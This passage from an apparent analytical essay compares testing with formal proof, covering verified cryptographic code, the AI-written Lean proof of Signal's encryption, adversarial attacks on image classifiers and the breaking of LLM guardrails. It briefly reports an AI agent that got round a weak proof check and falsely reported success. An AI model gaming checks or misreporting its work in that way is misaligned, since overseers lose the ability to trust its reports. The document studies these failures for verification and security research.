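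In the libcrux case, the code is right and the definition is wrong, so no sound proof could have shown that they match. An honest attempt would have failed and exposed the error, as happened with TimSort. Symbolic Software therefore goes too far when it says that even a completed proof would only have shown the code to be correct against the wrong definition. The case is evidence about unfinished proofs that people described as finished, and only weak evidence about how reliable finished proofs are.

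Bhargavan's claim is therefore true in a narrow sense, since none of the three findings shows verified code giving a wrong answer. But a user who read "verified" in the documentation would have assumed that a machine had checked the proof. Bhargavan was responding to the earlier findings, not to these three. A critical blog post, flyingpenguin's *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*, quotes him as later telling the news site The Register that "we did not do great with these advisories", referring to how the company told users about flaws.

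Nadim Kobeissi of Symbolic Software has since expanded the findings into a paper, *Verification Theatre* (2026), which lists 13 vulnerabilities in Cryspen's libraries, 9 in unverified code and 4 in specifications and proofs. One of the 9 caused real decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. By April, the firm's count had reached 16 across six projects (Symbolic Software, *The Verification Facade*, 2026). "Vulnerability" is a strong word for a wrong specification with correct code beneath it, and the firm is plainly hostile to Cryspen, but anyone can check its count. Kobeissi also found the same types of gap in Amazon's verified cryptographic library. The Cryspen and Amazon projects differed in how well they documented what they had not proved and in whether they ran their proofs automatically, neither of which requires new mathematics.

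Cryspen's verification work has also found a flaw that other developers missed. The flaw, KyberSlash, is that the time a computer takes to divide two numbers can reveal part of a secret key. According to Bhargavan's slides, *High Assurance Post Quantum Cryptography*, his team found it while verifying its own code, and other well-known libraries had it too.

### How often the proved code failed

We can add up the flaws these searches found. We leave out CompCert's crashes because Yang and colleagues don't say which part of the compiler caused them.

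| Where the flaw was | CompCert | Three distributed systems | Cryspen's libraries (Kobeissi) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified code | 6 | 11 | 9 | 26 |
| Specification, machine model or proof text | 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Verification tools | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Proved code violating its theorem | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The zero in the last row is weaker evidence than it looks, because code cannot violate a true theorem whose assumptions hold, so any failure must fall in another row. Even Verdi's memory crash is classed as an interface bug. Stronger evidence comes from two searches that looked for mistakes in the proved parts and could compare the results with unverified equivalents. Neither the search of CompCert's optimiser nor the search of the three protocols found any, although the same kinds of code had bugs in every unverified system the researchers examined.

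Nearly all the flaws were in the trusted base or other unproved code, and these parts were often small. In HACL*, the unverified connecting code is little more than 1% of the generated code, yet it accounted for most of the bugs that Bhargavan describes. Fonseca and colleagues traced the 16 bugs they found to components that typically had only a few hundred lines. They then built tests for those components, which detected 13 of the bugs. A proof can thus reduce the work of finding flaws by narrowing where testers look, but developers who rely on the proof alone will probably miss most of the flaws.

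The participant in the 2019 discussion was probably right that a short definition is easier to search for flaws than a whole program, but this helps only if someone searches it. The wrong decompression formula was in a public file from August 2024 until February 2026, and a reader could have caught it by comparing one line with the published standard. There is no published standard of safe behaviour against which to check a definition for an AI system, so a similar error would be much harder to recognise.

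## The AI-written proof of Signal's encryption code

The main practical objection to formal proof has long been the amount of work it takes. The seL4 proof took about 20 person-years, in which a rival could have written several kernels without proofs. In 2026 AI agents began to write proofs of this kind in weeks or even hours. In the most ambitious example, Google DeepMind's agents proved security properties of the code that encrypts messages in the app Signal. WhatsApp and Google Messages use the same encryption protocol.

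*Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) announced the proof on 10 November. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) describe the system of that name, which produced the proof. They believe nobody had previously connected a protocol's security guarantees to the unmodified code of a widely used implementation. Most proofs about cryptographic protocols cover only the design, as Xataka's *Verificar el código de Signal era un reto que llevaba años* notes.

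### What Signal promises

Signal's protocol starts with a handshake called PQXDH, in which two phones agree on a secret key even if one of them is offline and has only left some information on a server. After that, a procedure called the Triple Ratchet keeps changing the key. In simplified form, each new key comes from the previous one through a function H that is easy to compute and infeasible to reverse:

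k₂ = H(k₁), k₃ = H(k₂), and so on.

A thief who copies k₃ from a phone can't work back to k₂, so earlier messages stay secret, a property called *forward secrecy*. The thief could still compute k₄ and every later key, so the phones regularly exchange fresh random values and mix them into the keys. After that, a thief who no longer has access to either phone can't follow the conversation, which is called *post-compromise security*. Libnanews' *Signal* notes that this recovery doesn't work against an intruder who keeps access to the secrets.

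A programming mistake can undo all this. If a phone kept k₂ in memory after using it, a thief could read old messages even though the design was sound.

### From security goals to machine instructions

The team first decided which properties and which part of the code to cover. According to the DeepMind account quoted in *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI* (Schneier, 2026), people and AI models then wrote those properties in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, and human experts reviewed every specification.

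The agents also needed a description of the machine. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* explains that the agents wrote Lean definitions of what each instruction does on an AArch64 processor, the type found in most phones. Other definitions cover memory and how Linux runs a program and handles its requests.

Agents running on Google's Gemini Carbon model then wrote the proofs in two layers. About 1.2 million lines of Lean show that the specified protocol has the security properties, and about 5.3 million show that the machine code does what the specified protocol does. If no attacker of the stated kind can defeat the specified protocol, and the machine code never departs from it, no such attacker can defeat the machine code. The paper gives the total as about 6.5 million lines, though a summary attached to the announcement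 by Kohli and Chaudhuri gives it as "over three million".

The seL4 proof has a similar structure, but it originally covered only the C code and assumed the compiler was correct. AlphaProof Code starts from the compiled program, so a compiler bug that broke one of the proved properties would make the proof fail. The disadvantage is that the theorem applies to only one particular compiled program.

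An agent told to produce a proof may instead make the check succeed by weakening the theorem or adding an axiom that assumes what it has to prove. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes a project in which AI agents wrote and verified security software, and one agent got round a weak check and reported success. AlphaProof Code accepts a proof only if Lean's own checker confirms it against the approved specification, a kind of safeguard the libcrux proofs lacked.

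Lean checks every step of the proof, so nobody has to read most of its more than six million lines. People do have to trust about 26,000 lines of specifications and machine description. A reader of Schneier's blog estimated that a paperback has about 10,000 lines, which would make the whole proof 650 paperbacks and the trusted part fewer than three. Proof checking would not catch an error in the trusted part, just as it did not catch the missing 16-bit limit in CompCert's processor model. Testing is still useful here, because testers can look for errors in a machine description by running the same instructions on a real chip and comparing the results.

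The agents also audited the finished work and flagged about 1% of the codebase for people to review, or about 65,000 lines if that means 1% of all the Lean. This saved a great deal of time, but it relied on the agents to recognise what needed attention. Lean's checker would catch a false step in a proof even if the agents missed it, but it would accept a definition that is valid Lean and means the wrong thing. It would therefore be safer for people to read all 26,000 trusted lines, including those the agents don't flag.

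### Two old bugs

Chaudhuri and colleagues also ran a control experiment, in which they reintroduced two real bugs that Signal's developers had fixed into test versions of the program. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reports that in both cases the system produced a machine-checked proof that the altered program violated one of the security theorems. Such a proof is better evidence than a failed attempt to prove the program secure, which might only mean that the agents got stuck.

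The experiment shows that the theorems rule out some faulty code. IronFleet's specification failed a comparable check with one deliberately broken program, while Signal's passed with two. But even if the two bugs were a random sample of those that matter, detecting both would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a detection rate as low as 22%, because 0.22² is about 0.05. They weren't a random sample, since both were already known and people tend to write specifications with known problems in mind.

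AlphaProof Code found no new vulnerabilities in the current code. If the proof's assumptions hold, years of review, testing and public scrutiny had already removed every violation of these theorems from the code the proof covers. Ordinary methods can evidently get a small, heavily studied piece of software right, but they couldn't show that no violations remained. Developers had released code with such violations before, as the two old bugs show.

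### What the theorems leave out

The proof covers less than the headlines suggested. According to EconoTimes, the researchers verified a small command-line program linked to libsignal, Signal's main code library, and looked only at setting up one-to-one conversations and exchanging messages. They did not verify the rest of the library or the phone app. Tom's Hardware gives the example of a tampered app that copies messages and sends them elsewhere, which a proof about the encryption probably wouldn't detect.

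The proof also left out key generation. If a phone chose its keys predictably, an attacker could guess them and read the messages even if every theorem held. Debian, a widely used version of Linux, had a fault of this kind from 2006 to 2008 that limited some types of key to about 32,000 possibilities.

The program includes the low-level cryptographic functions, but the proof represents them by contracts and assumptions. A contract states what a function computes, and someone could in principle prove from the code that the function meets it. But for the functions in common use, nobody knows how to prove the assumption that no attacker can break them. Rabin's proof had the same limitation.

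AI may make these assumptions less safe. AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* reports that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found new attacks on two cryptographic algorithms. NIST, the American standards agency, was evaluating one of them as a way to resist quantum computers. The article does not connect either attack with Signal, but a successful attack on a function that Signal uses could make the security theorem useless even if the proof contained no errors.

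The theorems also differ in the attackers they cover. For an attacker with an ordinary computer, Chaudhuri and colleagues give a computational proof, which shows, as Rabin's did, that anyone who could break the protocol could also solve a problem assumed to be hard. For an attacker who may have a quantum computer in future, they prove only that the handshake stays secret, and the proof is symbolic. It assumes the cryptographic functions are perfect and shows that an attacker can't learn a secret by intercepting and recombining messages. This method can expose flaws in the design of the exchange but not weaknesses in the functions. The project therefore gives weaker assurance against quantum computers, which Signal redesigned its handshake to resist.

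### How far costs have fallen

According to DeepMind, verifying Signal took four weeks. That is calendar time, so it isn't directly comparable with seL4's person-years. If the paper's nine authors had all worked on it full-time, four weeks would be about eight months of one person's work. The true figure could be higher or lower, depending on how much they and others contributed and whether the four weeks include building the system.

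Google would not disclose the project's cost, according to Infobae's *Google DeepMind usó IA para verificar matemáticamente la seguridad del cifrado* (2026), which draws on an account in Wired. The researchers acknowledged that they had a head start because Signal had already verified smaller portions of its code. In April 2026, Signal had joined Max Tegmark's Beneficial AI Foundation and Lean FRO, which develops Lean, in a public project to verify the protocol and eventually the whole app.

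Other projects have published figures on cost. Microsoft has been rewriting parts of SymCrypt, the cryptographic library in Windows, in the programming language Rust and verifying the new code with Lean. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) estimates that this approach costs a few dollars per line of Rust, with wide variation. AI agents wrote about 5,100 theorems and 125,000 lines of proof for several standard algorithms, including ML-KEM, the key-agreement method that libcrux also implements. At an assumed $150,000 per person-year, seL4's proof cost about $400 per line of C, roughly a hundred times as much. The comparison is rough because a kernel may be harder to verify than an encryption routine, and the Rust estimate appears to include the cost of running the models but not the time of the people directing them.

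*An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) describes CryptoProver, a system that verifies existing libraries in hours without changing the code that runs. One of these libraries, curve25519-dalek, provides some of Signal's low-level cryptography, so proofs like this could eventually replace some of the contracts that AlphaProof Code assumes without proof. Someone would first have to show that each contract means the same thing in both projects. The time estimate also depends on people supplying the top-level contracts and a trusted library of basic facts. In another case, CryptoProver verified the standard version of an encryption routine but not the faster versions that use special processor instructions.

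The lowest costs are for problems that already have specifications. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026) reports that agents proved every theorem in a set of benchmark problems, at a median of three minutes and about a dollar per theorem. Even Haiku 5.5, a small and cheap Anthropic model, proved the ten most expensive theorems. But according to the same paper, the verifier's developers don't know how well this carries over to their customers' code, for which someone has to write the specifications from scratch.

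The saving looks smaller when people remain closely involved. Lean FRO (2026) describes an AI-assisted proof about a programming language that took 27 working days, against an estimated five or six months without AI. That is a speed-up of four or five times, if the estimate is right.

A developer also has to keep a proof up to date. A new release of Signal would produce new machine code, so at least part of the AlphaProof Code proof would need redoing. It's unclear how much work that would take, but experience with some earlier proofs is encouraging. Cryspen, the company behind libcrux, wrote them about the core of Signal's new post-quantum code. Cryspen's *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition* explains that these proofs run automatically whenever the code changes. Signal's own engineers maintain and extend them in their normal work.

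*SafeJIT* (2026) describes another proof that extends to machine code. When one function changes, Lean mostly has to recheck only that function's proof. But the proof has about 75 lines for every line of C, up from 45 in an early version, and it grew fastest when the developers added features that make the program run faster. A company that competes on speed would want those features, so the work of proof may grow as the product improves.

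### Deciding what to prove

Chaudhuri and colleagues found that they spent most of their effort on specifications rather than proofs. Tom's Hardware quotes their main lesson: "once proofs become cheap, the hard question is what to prove".

Suppose proofs make up a fraction f of the total work, and AI makes them k times cheaper. If everything else costs the same as before, the total cost falls to

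(1 − f) + f/k

of what it was. If proofs were 90% of the work and became a hundred times cheaper, the total would fall to about 11%. Specifications and other human work would then make up more than nine-tenths of what was left, and even free proofs could not bring the total below 10%. Further progress in proving theorems would therefore save very little unless specifications became cheaper too.

Specifying security is hard because the assumed attacker has to be strong enough to be realistic but not so strong that no protocol could resist. A thief who has today's key can read today's message, so a specification of forward secrecy must define which thefts are allowed and which messages should stay secret after each one. The theorem is false if the specification leaves out a necessary exception, and true but too weak to protect anyone if it includes too many. The researchers also called writing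 specifications against real code a stress test for the published literature, which suggests that they couldn't simply copy what they needed from earlier papers.

*The Prover Is the Judge* gives examples of what can go wrong. In one, code that encodes data for a post-quantum method was correct for only one of the method's settings. In another, a procedure for deriving keys had its parts in the wrong order, yet passed all the prover's checks. As proofs become easier to produce, developers will be able to verify a great deal of software against specifications that hardly anyone has read, so errors like these, and like those Symbolic Software found in libcrux's specification, could become more common.

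Chaudhuri told Wired that he didn't want AI to write both the specifications and the proofs, which he compared to taking an exam you wrote yourself. At DeepMind, models help draft specifications and experts approve them, which seems a sensible compromise. But few people know enough about both a given system and formal logic to approve its specifications, and this limits how fast the method can spread. Kleppmann's prediction about the cost of proofs looks right so far, but his optimism about specifications is still untested.

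### Proofs about the software around a model

Developers could already use these methods on some of the software that surrounds an AI model. Suppose an AI agent can request payments, and every request goes through a small program that checks for approval. The specification might be that no payment goes out unless a named person has approved its amount and recipient. The proof can cover any output from the agent, much as the seL4 proof covered any behavior by programs running on the kernel, so nobody has to understand the model to prove that the program blocks unapproved payments.

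*PerMIT* (2026) applies a similar idea to the memory that an AI agent keeps between tasks. It gives a Lean proof of a guarantee about the agent's actions when there is a single user, and translating the argument into Lean exposed mistakes in the original specification. The Lean proof does not yet cover the multi-user version or the probability bounds. This is a useful kind of narrow safety property, and at 2026 prices a developer could probably afford to prove it without falling behind competitors.

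Even a perfect proof about the payment program would leave some obvious dangers. The agent might persuade someone to approve a payment that should never be made, or do harm through a channel that doesn't involve payments. The developers would have to think of those possibilities before they could write a specification that covers them.

AI has made both proof and flaw-finding cheaper, so the fall in proof costs doesn't automatically favour proof. *The Prover Is the Judge* notes that frontier models already discover exploitable vulnerabilities, and a developer can use one to search for flaws without first writing a specification. Proof now looks like good value for a payment check or an encryption library, where the specification is relatively short and a failure could do serious harm. For a large product whose requirements change every month, searching for flaws will probably still give more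 protection for the same money, at least until specifications also become easier to write.

None of these projects proves anything about what a trained network will do. AlphaProof Code's agents could write millions of lines of proof because people could state, in about 26,000 lines, what Signal should guarantee and how the processor behaves. No one has written a comparable statement of what it means for a language model to be honest or to have good goals. For proofs about ordinary code, the agents of 2026 arguably have the deductive skill that Yudkowsky's 2005 plan required, but someone would still have to tell them what to prove about a network's goals. Researchers can state some properties of a network exactly, such as the stability of an image's label, but these are much narrower.

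## Image classifiers under attack

Image classifiers allow the most direct comparison of testing and proof on neural networks, because researchers have spent years both testing whether a classifier's label stays the same when the image changes slightly and trying to prove that it does.

An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a network give the wrong answer. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) counts an altered picture as adversarial if it is close to the original by some measure of distance and the network mislabels it. A computer stores a colour picture as three numbers per pixel, each from 0 to 255. One common rule lets an attacker change every number by up to 8, written 8/255, and the result looks the same to a person.

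Many of these experiments use CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as cats and trucks. Each photograph consists of 3,072 numbers. If each number can change by up to 8 in either direction, it has 17 possible values, so a single photograph has about 10^3,780 altered versions. Random changes of this size rarely fool a network, so a tester who sampled them would probably find no failures. An ordinary network labels about 95% of the original photographs correctly, but an attacker who searches for harmful changes of this size can make it mislabel nearly all of them.

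### Defences that passed their authors' tests

By 2018 researchers had proposed many ways to make networks resist such changes. Their evidence was usually that their own attacks on these defences had failed. Athalye and colleagues checked nine defences accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were meant to withstand an attacker who knows everything about the network, and none came with a proof. Athalye's team broke six completely and one partially, while keeping to the limits on changes that each defence's creators had set. Their attacks reduced the accuracy of the six to between 0% and 9%.

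All seven broken defences disrupted the information that standard attacks use to guide their search, so those attacks failed even though adversarial examples still existed. Athalye and colleagues list signs of this problem that the defences' designers could have checked for. For example, an attack that may change a picture without limit should always succeed, since it could replace the picture with a different one. If it fails, the attack is faulty, and its failures under stricter limits are little evidence that the defence works.

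The other two defences used versions of *adversarial training*, in which developers find adversarial examples during training and teach the network to label them correctly. One of them kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against perturbations of up to about 8/255, and the new attacks did not contradict the claims in its paper.

Researchers responded by testing defences more carefully. An *adaptive attack* is one designed for a particular defence by someone who knows how it works. According to Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, hardly any defences had faced one in 2017, about a third had in 2018, and nearly all had by 2020. They examined thirteen defences from leading conferences, almost all of which had withstood adaptive attacks by their designers, and broke all thirteen. Most gave no protection at all. The designers accepted the results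 in every case but one, where they didn't reply.

Together, the two studies broke 20 of 22 defences at least partially. The 22 are not a random sample, because Tramèr and colleagues picked theirs to illustrate different ideas, but they chose their thirteen before they knew the results and reported every one. An author's report that a defence had survived attack was evidently very little reason to trust the defence.

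The designers of these defences were unlikely to find flaws in them, but a few specialists were likely to. These specialists, Tramèr and colleagues, used well-known tools and simpler attacks than the designers had tried. The designers had often reused an attack that worked on an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. They may also have been less eager to break their own defences.

This is partly encouraging for flaw-finding, because a few outside experts could quickly correct claims that had passed peer review. But Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, since no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences, so each new defence needs fresh work by skilled people. Athalye and colleagues also point out that a defender has to rule out every attack, because an attacker needs only one that works.

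### Certifying by adding noise

*Certified robustness* is a proved guarantee that a network's answer stays the same for every input within a stated distance of a given one. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) showed how to get such a guarantee for a classifier of any size or design.

Their method, *randomized smoothing*, makes many copies of a picture and adds different random noise to each. The original classifier labels all the copies, and the smoothed classifier returns the most common label. The noise follows a bell curve whose width, σ, the developer chooses. Let p_A be the share of noisy copies that get the most common label and p_B the share that get the runner-up. The smoothed classifier's answer then cannot change for any alteration smaller than

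R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, σ is 0.5, and the classifier labels 90% of the copies "cat" and 10% "dog". Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28, so R is 0.25 × 2.56, or 0.64. R is a distance, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values. An attacker limited to a distance of 0.64 could change one value by 163 steps out of 255, or 100 values by 16 steps each.

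The guarantee holds because the clouds of noisy copies around the original picture and a slightly altered one overlap heavily, which limits how much the vote can change. If the attacker moves the picture by 0.3, "cat" still gets at least 75% of the votes, even with the least favourable classifier that gives it 90% on the original. Its share can't fall to half until the picture has moved by 0.64. Cohen and colleagues also proved that the vote shares alone can't guarantee a larger radius.

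Nobody can compute the vote shares exactly for a neural network, so the developer has to estimate them by sampling. If 1,000 noisy copies all get the label "cat", the 3/n rule gives 95% confidence that the true share is at least 99.7%. With σ at 0.5, the radius is about 1.37. If 100,000 copies all get that label, the radius rises only to about 2.0.

Sampling is valid here because the defender draws the noise. The theorem extends the result to every alteration within the radius, including those an attacker would choose. The method needs both testing and proof, as does Mitra's work on keeping cars in lane.

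At the time, smoothing was the only method that could certify classifiers for ImageNet, a much harder collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Cohen and colleagues guaranteed correct answers on 49% of pictures at a radius of 0.5, and on 12% at a radius of 3. The smoothed classifiers they used for these two radii were 67% and 44% accurate on unaltered pictures, compared with 78% for the standard network that Athalye and colleagues used. Smoothing also makes the classifier slower, because it has to label many copies of each picture.

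The radii are smaller than they sound. An ImageNet picture typically consists of about 150,000 numbers, so a distance of 3 spread evenly over them changes each number by about 2 on a scale of 0 to 255. Changing every number by 8 would give a distance of about 12, far outside any radius that Cohen and colleagues report.

### Exact verifiers

Other tools analyze the network's arithmetic to try to determine with certainty whether an adversarial example exists. They start with the range of values each input can take and calculate the range of each later value, layer by layer. If the score for the correct label stays above every other score throughout these ranges, no adversarial example exists within the limit.

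Suppose a tiny network has one input x between 0.4 and 0.6, and two internal units that calculate

a = max(0, x − 0.5) and b = max(0, 0.5 − x).

The output is a + b, and we want to prove that it stays below 0.15. Each unit ranges from 0 to 0.1, so adding the ranges gives an upper limit of 0.2. This limit is too high because a and b can't both be large at once. To get a lower one, we split the problem at x = 0.5. In the lower half a is zero, and in the upper half b is zero, so the output is at most 0.1 in each half and stays below 0.15.

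The best current tools combine a tighter way of calculating ranges with this kind of splitting. Larger networks are much harder to verify because each unit that might be either zero or positive can double the number of cases. Thirty such units could produce a billion cases.

According to Cohen and colleagues, as of 2019 no exact method had worked on a network with more than about 100,000 internal values. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report more recent results in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The largest network in the competition was VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, proved all 18 properties set for that network, though some of these allowed changes to only a single pixel.

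A network's design, as well as its size, can make it hard to verify. The competition also included two vision transformers, which use the same basic design as language models. Their designers had shrunk them to fewer than 80,000 parameters each to make verification feasible. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of 200 properties, with pixel values allowed to change by just one step in 255. Researchers have also written compact proofs about very small transformers, but GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had 175 billion parameters.

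Relying on a proof means trusting the verifier, and verifiers make mistakes. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample, including α,β-CROWN, which did so once. Another tool, ACT, reported proving all 200 of the transformer properties. That could be a real advance or a bug, and we can't tell which from the scores, because the benchmark's designers had removed nearly all the pictures with known adversarial examples. A tool that approved everything would probably not have lost any points.

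Vibecheck came second. Its developers built it in two months with the AI programming tool Claude Code. It solved 3,108 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, compared with 3,164 for the winner, and the organisers counted none of its answers as wrong. Confidence that its proofs are correct still depends on testing the tool itself. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check, as Lean did for the Signal proof. Many verifiers still ignore rounding errors in the network's arithmetic.

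### What a certificate costs in accuracy

Konstantin Kaulen, who proposed one of the competition's benchmarks, says it contains networks that are state of the art among those trained for certification. We can compare one of them with other networks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. For adversarial training, we use more recent results than the 47% from 2018. By 2024, the public leaderboard RobustBench listed networks that kept more than 70% accuracy under its standard set of attacks, partly because developers had used larger networks and far more training data.

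| Network | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95% | Near 0% | None |
| Adversarial training, best by 2024 | About 94% | Over 70% in tests | None |
| Trained for certification, 2026 | 57.2% | Between 35.5% and 36.8% | 35.5% |

The range in the last row comes from the verifier α,β-CROWN, which ran for up to 1,000 seconds on each of 10,000 test pictures. For 35.49% of them, it proved that the network's answer was right and would stay right under any permitted change. It ran out of time on another 1.34%. The network got the rest wrong, either unaltered or after some permitted change. A perfect attacker could therefore push the network's accuracy below 37%, but not below 35.49%.

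For this network, proof therefore gives almost the same figure as the best possible test. The drawback is that training the network to make a proof feasible leaves it wrong on more than four in ten unaltered pictures. A developer who adopted it would have a much worse product than a rival who relied on adversarial training, and the rival's network also looks more robust. Some future attack might reduce the rival's 70%, but it would have to halve that figure before the certified network did better. This is possible, since earlier defences were broken, but adversarial training also withstood the attackers of 2018 better than other approaches did.

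Certification sacrifices less accuracy when the permitted changes are smaller. At 2/255, a network of the same design gets 83.5% of unaltered pictures right and has a certified accuracy of 66.0%. A wider version gets 85.4% of unaltered pictures right, but its certified accuracy is only 60.3%. The wider network isn't necessarily less robust, because the verifier ran out of time on 14% of its pictures, compared with 7% for the narrower one. If all the undecided pictures were safe, the wider network would be ahead, at 74.6% to 72.6%. A developer who needs certificates may have to choose a network that is easier to verify over a better one.

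Verification also takes a lot of computing. Across the six networks in Kaulen's benchmark, the verifier timed out on 2,994 of 60,000 pictures. At 1,000 seconds each, those timeouts used nearly five weeks of running time without producing an answer.

Even certified accuracy is partly a test result. The proof covers every small change to a particular picture, but the 35.49% comes from a sample of 10,000 pictures. It therefore has a margin of error of about one percentage point and applies only to similar pictures. It also depends on the labels people gave the pictures in the sample. When the classifier is used on a new picture, the certificate doesn't show that its answer is right.

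### Whether the certified property matters

An attacker has no reason to stay within the limit of 8/255. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel is hardly noticeable to a person, but it may change the pixel values along every sharp edge by far more than 8, and the certificate doesn't cover such a change. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop organised for the US National Science Foundation, calls many of the threats that robustness researchers study narrow and artificial. In practice, pictures change because of rain, fog or things that people do to the scene.

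Some of the VNN-COMP benchmarks use more realistic changes. One tests whether a robot's classifier would still recognise an object if the camera moved. This is closer to what a robot needs, but the movements are tiny, such as a hundredth of a millimetre. Another uses networks that read German traffic signs. Tools found adversarial examples for 36 of its 45 problems and did not prove the networks safe on any of the other nine. The adversarial examples are still useful to a developer because each one shows a flaw.

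Verification is more convincing when a network's inputs have a clear physical meaning. ACAS Xu is a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each has five inputs describing the positions and movements of the aircraft, so engineers can state what the advice should be over a range of situations. Early attempts to verify these networks took up to several days per property, and some never finished. In 2026 three tools settled all 186 verification problems, each within about two minutes. Some of the answers were counterexamples, cases where a network violated the property being checked, so the results do not show that the networks are safe throughout.

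For text, it's hard even to define a small change. Adding the word "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, while a complete rewrite can preserve it. To deal with this, one VNN-COMP benchmark represents each sentence as a point described by 30 numbers. It takes a sentence, such as a user asking whether a chatbot is human, and uses the smallest box that contains the points for several rephrasings. The verifier must then show that a small classifier gives the same answer everywhere in the box. The best tools proved this for 418 boxes and found counterexamples in 662. But a point inside a box may not correspond to any real sentence, and a rephrasing that nobody thought of may fall outside the box, where the proof doesn't apply.

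### Safeguards on language models

Developers of language models add safeguards, often called guardrails, meant to block harmful requests. Attackers try to get past them with *jailbreaks*, prompts that lead a model to ignore its rules, and with *prompt injections*, instructions hidden in material the model reads. Published defences against these attacks have fared much like the image defences. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports getting past 12 of them, with success rates above 90% against most. In their original evaluations, most of the 12 had attack success rates near zero.

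Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at NIST, argues in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) that no set of guardrails could fix this completely. The paper extends a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system that can express basic arithmetic, and whose rules a machine could apply, leaves some true statements unprovable. Adding one of those statements as a new rule still leaves others unprovable. Vassilev applies similar reasoning to guardrails and concludes that for any finite set of them, some prompt will get through. The journal IEEE Security & Privacy published the paper in May 2026.

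Vassilev's conclusion depends on how he defines the problem. He calls a system aligned if it processes acceptable prompts and blocks undesirable ones, and secure if attackers can't force it out of that behaviour. The guardrails must be finite in number, and they have to screen prompts in ordinary language, which can express harmful intentions in endless ways. Without the requirement to process acceptable prompts, the claim would be false, because a system that refused everything would be perfectly secure. The claim also wouldn't apply to a system that accepted only a short list of approved commands, but that wouldn't really be a language model. Real models also limit the length of a prompt, so the number of possible prompts is finite, though far too large to check.

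The theorem also doesn't show how hard the successful prompt is to find. If finding it took a thousand experts a year, the guardrails would be good enough for most purposes. The argument is also about judging prompts, not controlling what a model can do. A program that blocks unapproved payments doesn't have to interpret language, so developers can still prove that it works.

Vassilev expects that some successful prompt will always exist. According to NIST's announcement, he therefore wants developers to reach a state in which "the cost of finding new exploits exceeds attackers' resources". He recommends that red teams search constantly for new attacks, that developers update the guardrails after each discovery, and that they prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. He admits that this may be expensive and gives only partial security.

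Some companies are trying to automate part of this work. Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* quotes an executive at the security company 1Password who wants every change to a model or its prompts to trigger a set of predefined attacks. This is a cheap way to check that an update hasn't reintroduced an old vulnerability. But the image defences of 2020 had also withstood attacks that worked on earlier systems, and were broken by people who studied each defence closely. A developer who follows Vassilev's advice will therefore have to keep paying for such expertise as long as the model is in use.

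## Estimating failures too rare to observe

A red team that gets past a model's safeguards shows that a harmful answer is possible, but not how often one will occur in ordinary use. If a language model gives no harmful answer in 10,000 tests, its developer can be 95% confident, by the 3/n rule, that the rate is below about 3 in 10,000. But deployed models process billions of queries a day, as Jones, Tong and colleagues point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). At a billion queries a day, a rate of 3 in 10,000 would mean 300,000 harmful answers daily.

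A model that gives a harmful answer to one query in a million has a 99% chance of passing all 10,000 tests, but at a billion queries a day it would give about 1,000 harmful answers daily. To support a claim of less than one a day, the developer would need about three billion tests with no harmful answers, and would have to check every answer. Researchers have therefore tried to extrapolate from near misses, to prove limits on a network's errors from its weights, and to estimate rare failures from the network's internal workings.

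### Extrapolating from near misses

Jones and colleagues get more information from each test by measuring how close it came to failing. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same query might get a refusal 999 times and a harmful answer once. The chance that a query produces the behaviour being tested for is its *elicitation probability*. Two queries that both got a refusal may differ in this probability by a factor of a thousand, which a record of passes and failures doesn't show.

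To forecast the worst query among n, Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p),

which rises as p rises. If S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ, they assume that for high scores

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b,

where a is negative. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the sample, then set S to 1/n and solve for ψ.

Suppose, for example, that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The size of the exponent falls by a third, from 6 to 4, when the sample grows from 100 queries to 1,000. On the fitted line, it falls by a third again with each further factor of ten, to 2.67 for the worst of 10,000 queries and 1.78 for the worst of 100,000. The worst of 100,000 queries should therefore produce a harmful answer about 1.7% of the time (10^−1.78), compared with once in 10,000 tries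 for the worst of 1,000.

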